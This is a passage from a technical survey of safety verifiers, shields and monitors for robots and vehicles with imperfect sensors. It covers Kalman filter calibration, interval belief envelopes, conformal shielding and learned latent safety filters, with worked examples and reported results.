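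One reason is nonlinearity. Jiang and colleagues simulated two tasks, estimating a battery's condition and locating a vehicle from the height of the terrain below it, with 300 set-ups per task and 1,000 runs per set-up. They divided the NEES by the number of variables, so a calibrated filter would score 1. The standard unscented filter typically scored 130 on the battery task and 16.4 on the terrain task. Their version repeats the approximation at several points across the range of likely states and averages the results, which reduced the scores to 1.28 and 4.05. The median error hardly changed, because the improvement came mainly from rare runs with very large errors, which matter most to a safety verifier. The terrain task remained difficult because several places can have the same height.

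Noise settings can make even a linear filter overconfident. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, used Kalman filters with a linear motion model to track road users in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. A calibrated filter's errors would exceed its 95 percent bound 5 percent of the time. The errors exceeded that bound 24.6 percent of the time in the best-calibrated version, and between 93.8 and 98.0 percent of the time in versions whose noise settings the researchers had tuned entirely for tracking performance. The tracking score was 73.5 for the best-calibrated version and only 73.8 with full tuning. Osterburg and colleagues call the test exploratory because the samples were not independent.

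Filters also understated their errors on other driving data. In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), only 45 percent of an unscented filter's position errors fell within its 90 percent interval. *KILO-EKF* (2026) found that the errors of standard extended filters often exceeded three stated standard deviations, which should happen about 0.3 percent of the time for each variable.

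These filters are not always overconfident. The filter in *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) had an average NEES of 1.93, below the expected range of 2.59 to 3.44, because its designers had accepted too large a variance for one quantity. In simulated robot motion, *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) improved calibration by learning how much to rely on the robot's contacts with its surroundings. Many of these studies also propose a new filter, so the researchers had a reason to choose conditions in which standard filters perform poorly. However, Osterburg and colleagues' best filter also failed their own test.

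A verifier cannot calculate the NEES during operation because the calculation requires the true state. It can calculate the normalised innovation squared, which compares each reading with the predicted reading. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) used both tests on a simulated drone tracker. The average NEES was 23.29 instead of 4, so typical errors were about 2.4 times as large as the filter stated. If the errors were Gaussian and the understatement uniform, a boundary at three stated standard deviations would have an exit probability of about 0.11 instead of 0.00135. The innovation statistic was below its expected value, which on its own would suggest that the filter overstated its uncertainty and might have led a designer to reduce the stated uncertainty even further.

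## Sets of beliefs for uncertain probabilities

All the filters described so far compute a single belief from estimated transition and sensor probabilities. That belief looks equally certain whether the estimates came from 50 test drives or 50,000. A set-based verifier keeps every belief consistent with the data and allows an action only if it passes under all of them. When data are scarce, the set is wide and the verifier blocks more actions, but as data accumulate the set shrinks and the verdicts approach those of the exact filter.

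### Alarm rates known only within bounds

In the icy-road example, the slip alarm sounded with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.1 on a good road. Suppose the designer knows only that these rates lie between 0.7 and 0.9 and between 0.05 and 0.2. The probability of ice just before the first reading is still 0.0925. If the alarm then sounds, the probability of ice is lowest when the alarm is least sensitive to ice and gives the most false alarms:

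0.0925 × 0.7 / (0.0925 × 0.7 + 0.9075 × 0.2) = 0.263.

It is highest in the opposite case:

0.0925 × 0.9 / (0.0925 × 0.9 + 0.9075 × 0.05) = 0.647.

The exit probability therefore lies between 0.053 and 0.130. The whole range is above the risk threshold of 0.05, so the verifier blocks the action whichever rates are correct.

The result is different if the alarm stays silent at the next step. The single belief then gave an exit probability of 0.030, and the verifier admitted the action. With the intervals, the prediction step turns the upper bound of 0.647 into 0.600. Silence has a probability of at most 0.3 on ice and at least 0.8 on a good road, so the probability of ice can be as high as

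0.600 × 0.3 / (0.600 × 0.3 + 0.400 × 0.8) = 0.360.

This gives an exit probability of 0.073, and the verifier blocks the action. The verdict depended on how accurate the estimated alarm rates were, which the single belief did not show.

The 0.073 is somewhat too high if the alarm's rates never change. It combines a rate of 0.9 on ice at the first step with a rate of 0.7 at the second, and no sensor with fixed rates has both. The worst fixed rates are 0.7 on ice and 0.05 on a good road, which give an exit probability of 0.056. The verifier would have to go back over the whole history at every step to find this tighter bound. Updating the range one step at a time takes less computation and covers sensors whose error rates change during a run.

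### From labelled images to intervals

Scarbro and Mangal apply this idea to machines with learned perception, such as the taxiing aircraft. They assume the transition probabilities are known exactly and only the perception network's errors are uncertain. Their model is an interval POMDP, which gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of each reading in each state.

The bounds come from labelled test data. If n images show the aircraft in state s and the network gives output o for k of them, the Clopper–Pearson method uses k and n to calculate an interval for the probability of o in s. Unlike the intervals from some simpler methods, this interval has at least the stated chance of containing the true probability for every sample size. If the network never mistook one particular position for another in 100 images of the first, the 95 percent interval for the probability of that error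 still runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 0.036.

The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. With 16 states and 16 outputs there are 256 intervals, and if each could miss with probability 0.05, up to 13 might be wrong on average. Scarbro and Mangal therefore make the error probabilities add up to the total that the designer accepts. Dividing a total of 0.05 equally allows each interval a miss probability of only about 0.0002. The upper end of the interval for the confusion that never occurred rises from 0.036 to 0.088 as a result.

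Estimating the errors separately for each state keeps the intervals valid when a new learned controller is used. The controller may steer the aircraft to positions that were rare in the test data, but this does not change how often the network misreads any given position. The intervals may fail if conditions, possibly including fog, change those error rates.

### Updating the belief envelope

The exact set of possible beliefs is too complicated to track. Its extreme points can multiply at every step, as they did with the unknown choices that Junges and colleagues studied, and dividing by the total probability can make the set non-convex. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a belief envelope, which stores only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The envelope includes some beliefs that could not occur. These extra beliefs can make the verifier block actions unnecessarily,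 but they cannot make it admit an action that fails under a possible belief.

The verifier finds each new bound by linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. The Bayes filter is not entirely linear, so the method adapts its three operations:

1. Predict: the new probabilities are weighted sums of the old ones, so this step is already linear.
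2. Weight: the filter multiplies each predicted probability y by the probability w of the reading, and both are now uncertain. Four linear inequalities, called a McCormick envelope, replace the product. If y lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and w between 0.7 and 0.9, the inequalities allow any value from 0.39 to 0.41 at y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, where the true product is 0.40.
3. Normalise: dividing by the total is not linear either, but a change of variables known as the Charnes–Cooper transformation gives a linear program with the same optimum.

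The paper works through a case with two states that never change. State 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the reading has a probability between 0.65 and 0.95 in state 1. The only other possible reading has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 there, and the two must add up to one, so the first range narrows to 0.7–0.9. In state 2, the reading has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. After the reading, the probability of state 1 is at least

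0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

and, by the same calculation with the opposite extremes, at most 0.871. The envelope is exact in this small case because the extremes lie at corners where the McCormick inequalities equal the true product.

The envelope is looser in larger models. In the taxiing task, Scarbro and Mangal compared it with a sample of the beliefs that the intervals allow. For each action, they calculated the lowest probability over each set that the action was acceptable. The envelope's value was lower by 0.048 on average. This difference may overstate the looseness, because the sample could have missed the worst belief, but a difference of that size matters when the verifier requires a probability of 0.95.

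### Two thresholds and what they guarantee

For each state, the verifier lists the actions that keep the system in a certified safe set C with probability at least γ. It admits an action a if L, the set of states whose lists include a, has probability at least β under every belief in the envelope. One more linear program finds the lowest probability of L over the envelope.

If b is the true belief and it lies in the envelope, then

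Pr(next state in C) = Σ_s b(s) · Pr(next state in C | s, a)
≥ Σ_{s in L} b(s) · γ
≥ βγ.

The first inequality ignores the states outside L and uses the minimum γ for those inside it. The second uses the admission test.

This rule uses less information than the exit probability. In the road example, holding speed keeps the car in the recoverable set with probability 0.999 on a good road and 0.8 on ice, so with γ at 0.95 the action is on the list only for good road. With β also at 0.95, the verifier admits the action only if the probability of ice is at most 0.05. The exit probability is then at most 0.011, far below the general bound of 0.0975. A direct threshold of 0.05 on the exit probability would permit a probability of ice up to 0.246. Since the exit probability is also a linear function of the belief, a linear program could find its highest value over the same envelope. However, any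 existing method for systems with visible states can supply the lists, which is an advantage of this rule.

Scarbro and Mangal extend the one-step bound to a run of H steps. With probability at least λ over the choice of test data, the intervals are correct, in which case the system stays in C throughout the run with probability at least (βγ)^H. If β is 0.95, γ is 1 and H is 20, the guaranteed probability is 0.358.

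The proof needs an extra condition. It applies the admission test to runs that have stayed in C so far, but the test covers all runs with the same readings. Suppose the system has left C with probability 0.5, and the action is on the list there because it would probably bring the system back. With probability 0.45 the system is in C and the action is on the list, and with probability 0.05 the system is in C and the action is not on the list. The action passes the test at 0.95, but it is acceptable in only 90 percent of the runs still in C. The theorem holds if the system can never return to C and no action is on the list outside C.

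### Results in four simulated tasks

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method with controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). When the verifier blocked an action, it replaced it with a random admissible one. There was no fallback controller, so a run counted as stuck if the verifier blocked every action. In a Simplex design, a fallback controller would take over at that point, and the outcome would depend on how well that controller worked.

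The four tasks were TaxiNet, following a runway centreline (16 states and 16 possible readings); Obstacle, crossing a grid with obstacles (50 states and 3 readings); CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart (82 states and 82 readings); and Refuel, crossing a grid with limited fuel (344 states and 29 readings). The table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs for each method, at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. The remaining runs finished safely. Each entry comes from 200 runs with error rates drawn at random from the intervals.

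| Method | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck | CartPole: failed / stuck | Refuel: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Sample of up to 500 possible beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief from the best estimates | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
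| Possible states without probabilities | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too slow |

In the Obstacle task, the failure rate with the envelope was about a third of the rate with the single belief, but most of the reduction came from stopping more runs. Among runs that did not get stuck, 28 percent failed with the envelope and 34 percent with the single belief.

The advantage in TaxiNet is less certain. The envelope's failure rate of 25.5 percent was at a β of 0.90, the best of nine thresholds. At a stricter β of 0.95, which would be expected to reduce failures, it failed in 34 percent of runs, almost as often as the single belief at the same threshold. Chance may explain much of the difference. Another TaxiNet experiment used different interval widths and the worst error rates an optimiser could find. The lowest failure rates were 27 percent for the envelope and 29.5 percent for the single belief,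 but the envelope left 19.5 percent of those runs stuck, compared with 0.5 percent for the single belief.

If the designer chooses the threshold that gives the most safe runs, the single belief does better than the envelope in both tasks. It finished 63 percent of TaxiNet runs safely, compared with 53 percent, and 42 percent of Obstacle runs, compared with 31 percent. In Refuel, the verifier that used only the latest reading finished 97 percent of runs safely at its most permissive threshold and failed in the other 3 percent. In CartPole, the readings almost identified the state, so all the methods that could run did about equally well.

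All the TaxiNet failure rates are high for a safety mechanism, but the guarantee held in these tests. At a β of 0.95, the guaranteed minimum was 35.8 percent of TaxiNet runs staying safe, and 66 percent did. Intervals represent the designer's uncertainty about the sensor but cannot make the sensor more informative.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared the envelope with a conformal shield, which replaces the network's single output with a set of positions meant to contain the true one. On simulated TaxiNet images, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent, while the envelope failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent.

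On a server processor, one TaxiNet decision took an average of 0.0094 milliseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with the sample and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. The envelope would take up most of the 100 milliseconds between actions for a controller that acts ten times a second. The sample took 384 milliseconds in Refuel. It also gives no guarantee, because it may miss the worst belief. Scarbro and Mangal recommend the single belief as the default for lightweight use, and the envelope for small or slow systems whose readings are ambiguous.

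### Interval HMMs learned from simulations

Skurka and colleagues also use intervals, but they learn the transition probabilities as well. Their interval HMM represents every ordinary HMM whose probabilities lie within the bounds. After each sequence of readings, the monitor uses a version of the unrolling algorithm to compute the highest risk under any of these HMMs. If the true HMM is among them, this risk is never lower than the risk computed from the exact belief.

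The designer specifies the states and the possible transitions, and a program learns the intervals from simulated runs in which the true states are visible. Each interval starts almost as wide as possible and has a strength n, which works like a number of earlier observations. If the program sees a state N times and a particular transition from it k times, each end I of the interval becomes

(n · I + k) / (n + N).

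Suppose the initial interval is 0.01 to 0.99 with a strength of 10, and the transition occurs in 18 of 90 visits. The new interval is 0.181 to 0.279. If new data conflict with the old interval, the program uses a lower strength, so the old interval has less effect on the new one.

These intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs grows, but unlike the Clopper–Pearson intervals, they have no stated confidence level for a finite number of runs. In this example, if the true probability were 0.2, the interval after 90 visits would miss it more than a third of the time. The monitor is therefore guaranteed to be cautious only if the intervals contain the true values.

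The intervals stay wide for states that the system rarely visits. To narrow them efficiently, the program calculates the highest and lowest risk for a set of test sequences of readings. Where the gap is large, it starts new simulations from states that could have produced those readings, and it stops when the average gap is small enough. This refinement requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In a task where one robot watches another and tries to avoid it, refinement reached the same accuracy with about two thirds as much exploration. In a small version of the airport task, it made little difference.

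Skurka and colleagues compared four monitors that learned from the same amount of data. The two model-free monitors were a regression that estimates the risk directly from the readings and a neural network with conformal prediction. Of the other two, one used the interval HMM and the other used a plain HMM with a single estimate for each probability. The reference was an ideal monitor that knew the true HMM.

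In a robot task with 1,001 states, the plain HMM underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval HMM almost never did. Most of the plain HMM's errors were small. A further test used a model in which some dangerous regions were very hard to reach, so the training data contained few examples of them. In this test, the plain HMM rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk, while the interval HMM overestimated their risk because its intervals were still wide.

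Both model-free monitors were less accurate. The regression smoothed out the changes in risk, and the conformal monitor performed very poorly. Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal monitor's poor performance to its being designed for systems without random dynamics, so the comparison shows little about how one designed for random systems would perform. The model-based monitors also had an advantage because the designer had specified which states and transitions were possible.

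A second set of tests withheld some of the system's variables from the learner. The convergence guarantee does not apply to the resulting coarse models. On a coarse model of the board game snakes and ladders, the interval HMM significantly underestimated some risks, though for fewer sequences than the plain HMM did. The intervals around each probability account for limited data but not for missing variables.

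Model size was another limit. Every method gave results far from the ideal monitor's on an airport model with 10,760 states and on a coarse version of a larger one with 21,520 states. Skurka and colleagues suspect that learning stopped too early and that violations were too rare in the data. Learning the full version of the larger model did not finish within 12 hours.

For a robot task with 2,161 states and sequences of 12 readings, one risk estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval HMM, 1.8 with the plain HMM, 1.6 with the conformal monitor and 0.003 with the regression. The belief envelope was already too slow with 82 states. The interval HMM is faster than the envelope partly because it calculates only the highest risk, rather than the whole set of beliefs. But it has to process the stored readings again for each estimate, and like any HMM it cannot compare proposed actions.

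### Keeping only the possible states

The most cautious approach discards the probabilities and keeps only the set of states that the readings have not ruled out, called the support of the belief. After each action and reading, the new support contains every state that the action could lead to from a state in the old support and that could produce the reading. This requires knowing which transitions and readings are possible, but not how likely they are.

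A support-based shield uses these sets to rule out failure completely. Before deployment, a program finds the winning supports, from which some policy can avoid every unsafe state with certainty. During operation, the shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is also winning. Unlike (βγ)^H, this guarantee does not weaken as the run gets longer.

The main computational problem is the number of supports. Fifty states have about 10¹⁵ non-empty subsets, although many may be unreachable. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into overlapping parts and compute a separate shield for each. The system may take an action only if all the shields allow it. For a grid with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. In a task where one robot tries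 to intercept another, the undivided method handled up to 9,690 states and the divided method up to 49,235. Carr and colleagues claim an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but this fivefold increase in size is the largest in their timing results for which both sizes are known.

Faster computation does not make the rule less cautious. In the road example, the alarm can sound or stay silent on either surface, and the surface can change at every step, so both states remain possible after every reading. On ice, holding speed can take the car out of the recoverable set, so the shield blocks that action at every step. After a long series of silent readings, the exact belief gives ice a probability of only about 0.015 and the action an exit probability of 0.004, but the support still contains both states, just as it would after ten alarms. Even if the support contained only the good road, the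 shield would still block the action, because its exit probability there is 0.001 rather than zero.

The same thing happened in Scarbro and Mangal's TaxiNet tests. The perception network could confuse so many positions with one another that no support was winning, and an earlier, undivided version of the shield left 91 percent of runs stuck. In CartPole, where each reading left few possible states, the shield worked as well as the other shields.

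Limited data make the problem worse. If a confusion never occurred in 100 images, its probability could still be 0.036, so a designer who treats it as impossible loses the guarantee. But if the designer treats every such confusion as possible, no reading ever rules out a state.

### Bounded estimation errors

For continuous states, the corresponding assumption is that the estimated state is always within some distance δ of the true one. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) uses this assumption with a barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. An ordinary barrier condition limits how fast h may fall as the system approaches the boundary. A command based on a wrong estimate may let h fall too fast.

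Their robust version adds a safety margin to the condition:

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ c₁y + c₂y².

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, y measures how strongly the controller's command affects h, and the designer chooses the positive constants c₁ and c₂. The margin compensates for the command error that an estimation error causes. If the controller is continuous and the estimation error stays below a first limit, the system never leaves the safe set. Up to a second, higher limit, it stays within a larger set that also contains some unsafe states.

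The designer can build the controller without knowing δ, but needs it to determine which guarantee applies. An older method, the measurement-robust barrier function, requires a bound on the error in advance and sometimes has no solution where an ordinary barrier function exists. It always has a solution if commands can be arbitrarily strong, but real brakes and motors have limits. The theorem requires a continuous controller, which rules out an abrupt switch to a fallback controller, so it fits safety filters better than Simplex designs.

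Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor 2 units wide, with estimates that made it appear safer than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot left the safe set at an estimation error of only 0.1. With c₁ and c₂ both set to 2, the robot was safe at this error but stayed close to the middle of the corridor and did not try to follow its planned route. Very large constants can even reduce the error that the controller tolerates, because small changes in the estimate then cause sharp changes in its commands.

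Choosing δ involves the same difficulty as choosing the possible states. Gaussian errors have no upper limit. If a distance estimate has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the designer sets δ at 6 metres, independent errors would exceed it about once every 37 seconds at ten readings per second. With a δ of 10 metres, they would exceed it about once every two days, but the car would need 4 metres more room at all times.

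Bounds on road grip would restrict the car much more. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second. If the road may be wet, a worst-case rule lets it hold that speed for another half second only when the obstacle is at least 60 metres away. On a road known to be dry, 35 metres would be enough.

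## Monitors and latent states learned from data

Every method so far requires a designer to list the hidden conditions and describe how the sensors respond to them, which is very difficult with cameras. A colour image of 240 by 320 pixels has 230,400 numbers, and a Bayes filter would need the probability of each such image for every position the aircraft might be in. Scarbro and Mangal avoided this by treating the output of a perception network as the sensor reading, but their method needs labelled images for every state, so the number of states has to be small.

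Physical contact is also hard to model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of sweets. They think even a designer who knows where every object is would find it extremely difficult to model the gripper, the soft bag, the loose sweets and the table together.

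A network can learn such relationships from recorded runs, and once trained, it computes its output quickly. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives this speed as a reason for using learned monitors.

### Small automata checked against a model

Learning can help even when a good model exists, because it lets the slow calculations happen before deployment. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* describes a method that turns an HMM into a finite automaton. During operation, each reading moves the automaton to its next state by a table lookup, without any probability calculations, and some states raise an alarm.

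In the paper's example, a car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and the sensor reports "icy" in the last two cases. The probability that the car has left the road is 0.1 after the readings "dry, icy" and 13/22 (about 0.59) after "dry, icy, icy". With a risk threshold of 0.25 and at most three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row gives the same verdict as the exact belief on every possible sequence.

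The learning algorithm builds the automaton from the answers to two kinds of query:

1. Should the monitor raise an alarm after this particular sequence? The program computes the exact risk from the HMM and compares it with the threshold.
2. Is this candidate automaton correct on every sequence up to a chosen length? A verification program searches for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies. If it finds one, the learning algorithm uses it to correct the automaton.

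The second query is coNP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. The verification program represents a sequence of readings as a policy that picks the next reading at each step and must pick the same one regardless of the hidden state. An existing tool then searches these policies without listing them one by one.

For a model of a vehicle with limited fuel, the program took 6 seconds to establish that a 31-state automaton missed no alarm on about 10²² sequences of up to ten readings. Checking a 394-state automaton for an airport model took 21 minutes. The checking time grows quickly with sequence length. On a three-state model of the icy road, one check took less than a second for ten readings and 21 minutes for 25. At ten readings per second, 25 readings cover only 2.5 seconds of driving.

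When the researchers replaced the verification step with tests on up to 100,000 random sequences, the learned monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. The automata became two to five times smaller when the researchers accepted either verdict for risks between 0.1 and 0.35.

These automata solve the problem of speed, but they are only as good as the underlying HMM, so the problem of the missing sensor model remains. They also evaluate the present state rather than a proposed action.

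### Networks that predict a safety score

Other learned monitors do not need an HMM. The designer writes the safety requirement as a formula that gives every run a score, called its robustness. For the requirement "stay at least 2 metres from every pedestrian", the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2 metres, so a negative score means a violation. In predictive monitoring, a network learns from recorded runs to predict a range for this score over the next few seconds. The monitors that Cairoli and colleagues study predict from the current state, which a verifier with imperfect sensors does not have.

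*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses only camera images. Earlier neural monitors for partly hidden systems handled one fixed requirement or a small family of them. In this monitor, a network turns a window of recent images into a list of basic scores, and an ordinary program combines these scores to evaluate any requirement in a much larger family. For "A and B" the program takes the smaller of the two scores, and for "A or B" the larger.

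Taking the smallest or largest of several scores never increases the largest error. If every basic score is within 0.3 metres of its true value, so is any combination of them formed by taking minimums and maximums. A single error margin therefore covers every requirement built this way, and the designer can change from one to another without retraining the network.

Hoxha and colleagues compared two versions of a monitor. One directly predicts scores for a whole time window, such as the smallest distance over the past 50 steps. The other predicts only the present distances and stores them. On a simulated pedestrian crossing, the first version gave bounds up to four times tighter for long windows, and the second did better for short ones. Both achieved the guaranteed error rate on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. However, the requirements concern the past, so the monitor can detect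 that a car has come too close to a pedestrian but cannot test what a proposed action would do.

### Conformal prediction

A network's prediction carries no guarantee on its own. Conformal prediction adds one by measuring the network's errors on data that it did not train on. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from an image, and the designer wants a lower bound on the distance that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.1. The procedure is as follows:

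1. Collect n = 19 labelled images and calculate how far the network overestimates the distance in each.
2. Sort the 19 errors and pick the one with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here this is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
3. Subtract that error from every new estimate. If the 18th smallest error is 1.9 metres, an estimate of 31 metres gives a lower bound of 29.1 metres.

This works because, if a new image comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places once it is added to the sorted list. The bound fails only if the new error falls in 19th or 20th place, which has probability 2/20 = 0.1. Unlike the Gaussian formula for the exit probability, this argument makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. It only requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally probable.

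The rank cannot be higher than n, so the designer needs at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is nine for an error rate of 0.1 and 999 for an error rate of 0.001.

The stated error rate is an average over the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. With 19 images, the designer has about an 8 percent chance of collecting a set for which the true error rate is above 0.2. The true error rate varies less from set to set when there is more calibration data.

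The rate also averages over situations, and more data of the same kind does not help with that. Suppose the bound fails in 6 percent of ordinary images and in 86 percent of images with low sun, which make up a twentieth of the total. The average is

0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.10,

so the guarantee holds even though the bound is nearly always wrong in low sun. Cairoli and colleagues describe the same problem at a crossing, where a vehicle may turn left, turn right or go straight on. Accurate predictions for common manoeuvres can make up for poor ones on a rare manoeuvre.

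One method calibrates each manoeuvre separately. A generative network produces possible future paths, a classifier sorts them by manoeuvre, and each manoeuvre gets its own error margin. This requires enough recorded runs of every manoeuvre, and it cannot help with a condition such as low sun unless someone has labelled it.

Conformal prediction needs no model, but its error rate, unlike an exit probability, is averaged over a population of cases, and the current case may be much riskier than average.

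### Conformal shielding

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to check actions. A program first calculates which actions are acceptable in each state, assuming the verifier can see the true state. An action is acceptable if some later policy keeps the probability of failure within the next few steps below a limit. The perception network then outputs a set of positions, and conformal calibration makes the set large enough to contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every position in the set.

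The shield therefore needs a model of how the aircraft moves, but not of how positions produce images. Unlike a belief, the set of positions depends only on the latest image, and all positions in it count equally. If it contains positions near both edges of the taxiway, steering left may be unacceptable from one and steering right from another, so the shield may block every action.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated taxiway, with a small wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. They collected 5,500 images and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. They used the test images to estimate how often each true state led to each predicted set. They then used a model checker to compute the probabilities of failing or getting stuck over up to 30 steps.

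Higher coverage made failures less likely, but it also enlarged the predicted sets, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95 percent coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that used only the network's single best guess. At 99 and 99.5 percent, it got stuck so often that it was less likely to complete the run than with that simpler shield. Scarbro and Mangal later found the same trade-off.

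Scarbro and colleagues claim local safety in their abstract but leave the guarantee to future work. The guarantee is difficult because the coverage of 1 − α holds only for states and images that resemble the calibration data. Those data come from an unshielded system that chooses actions at random, and a shielded robot under a learned controller visits different states.

Suppose the predicted set misses the true state in 2 percent of images near the centreline and in 30 percent near the edge. If a tenth of the calibration images come from near the edge, the overall miss rate is

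0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048,

which meets a target of 0.05. A new learned controller that spends 40 percent of its time near the edge raises the rate to

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.132,

although neither the network nor its calibration has changed. A software update to the learned controller can therefore void the guarantee. The error intervals of Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem because they apply to each state separately.

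Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded system in simulation, recalibrating on the new data, and repeating. However, each recalibration changes the shield and therefore which states the robot visits. They have not shown that this process converges.

### Latent safety filters

The conformal shield still needs a list of states and a model of motion. The filter of Nakamura and colleagues learns substitutes for both. Its main part is a world model, a network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next. The filter has four learned components:

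- An encoder combines the newest image with the previous prediction into a latent state z, a long list of numbers that summarises the observations so far.
- A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a.
- A classifier gives each latent state a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. It learns from images that people or a simulator have labelled as safe or failed.
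- A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of the average of V(z′) }.

Suppose the arm has just pulled the closed end of the bag up too fast. No sweets have fallen out yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.8, but the best available action leads to a value of −0.5. The value is then min{0.8, −0.5} = −0.5. The state is admissible but not recoverable, like the car's state 20 metres from the obstacle. The latent states with positive values correspond to the recoverable set, and the policy that picks the action with the highest value is the fallback controller.

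A latent state has far too many numbers for a grid, so the program learns V by reinforcement learning. It practises on futures that the world model generates, which means the robot does not have to spill any more sweets during this stage. To make the learning converge, the program uses a discounted version of the formula:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of the average of V(z′) }.

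The discount makes the values slightly too high. With γ = 0.95, a score of 0.8 and a best continuation of −0.03, the value is 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.012, so a state from which failure is unavoidable would be classified as recoverable. A threshold above zero gives some protection against this error. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action and admits the action only if that state's value exceeds the threshold, which was 0.4 in one experiment and 0.3 in another.

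### How a latent state differs from a belief

A network learns its latent state for a training task, usually reconstructing images or predicting the next ones. The latent state can therefore omit information from the history that bears on the hidden state, which a belief has to preserve. If two situations look the same but differ in risk, the training task does not require the network to distinguish them.

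The designer of a Kalman filter for a hot pan would include temperature as a variable. If no sensor measured it, the filter would report a large variance, and the verifier could respond to that. A latent state learned from colour images may not represent temperature at all, in which case it also contains no estimate of the uncertainty about temperature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call this an "unknown unknown".

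The numbers in a latent state also have no individual meaning. The world model for the bag of sweets uses 256 × 384 = 98,304 of them, and no formula turns these into the probability that the bag is about to spill. Some world models output a probability distribution over latent states, but training does not ensure that these probabilities match real frequencies.

The value function averages scores, so it does not supply the missing probability. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and to a value of −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.35, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 allows the action. A verifier that limits the exit probability to 0.05 would block it. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the worst of several sampled outcomes could replace the average, which would make the filter more cautious.

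### Results for the original filter

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering, and the filter received an image and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3 percent of all states as recoverable and 2.1 percent as unrecoverable. For a network with access to the car's true position, these rates were 1.1 and 0.8 percent. From 250 recoverable starting states, the learned fallback policy avoided the obstacle in 240 cases, and the policy that used the true position did so in 246. These results show that the learned components are accurate, but the experiment does not test them on hidden conditions, because the image and heading practically determine the car's state.

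In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the number of runs with a fallen block from 18 of 50 (36 percent) to 10 of 50 (20 percent), and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference. In one unsafe run, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

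The third test used a real arm and a bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They then deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, it spilled only one sweet. A well-trained controller had one spill with the filter and one without it, so the filter did not interfere with it.

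The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a different tabletop. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one of them, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the transition model had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. They give no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can all affect the verdict.

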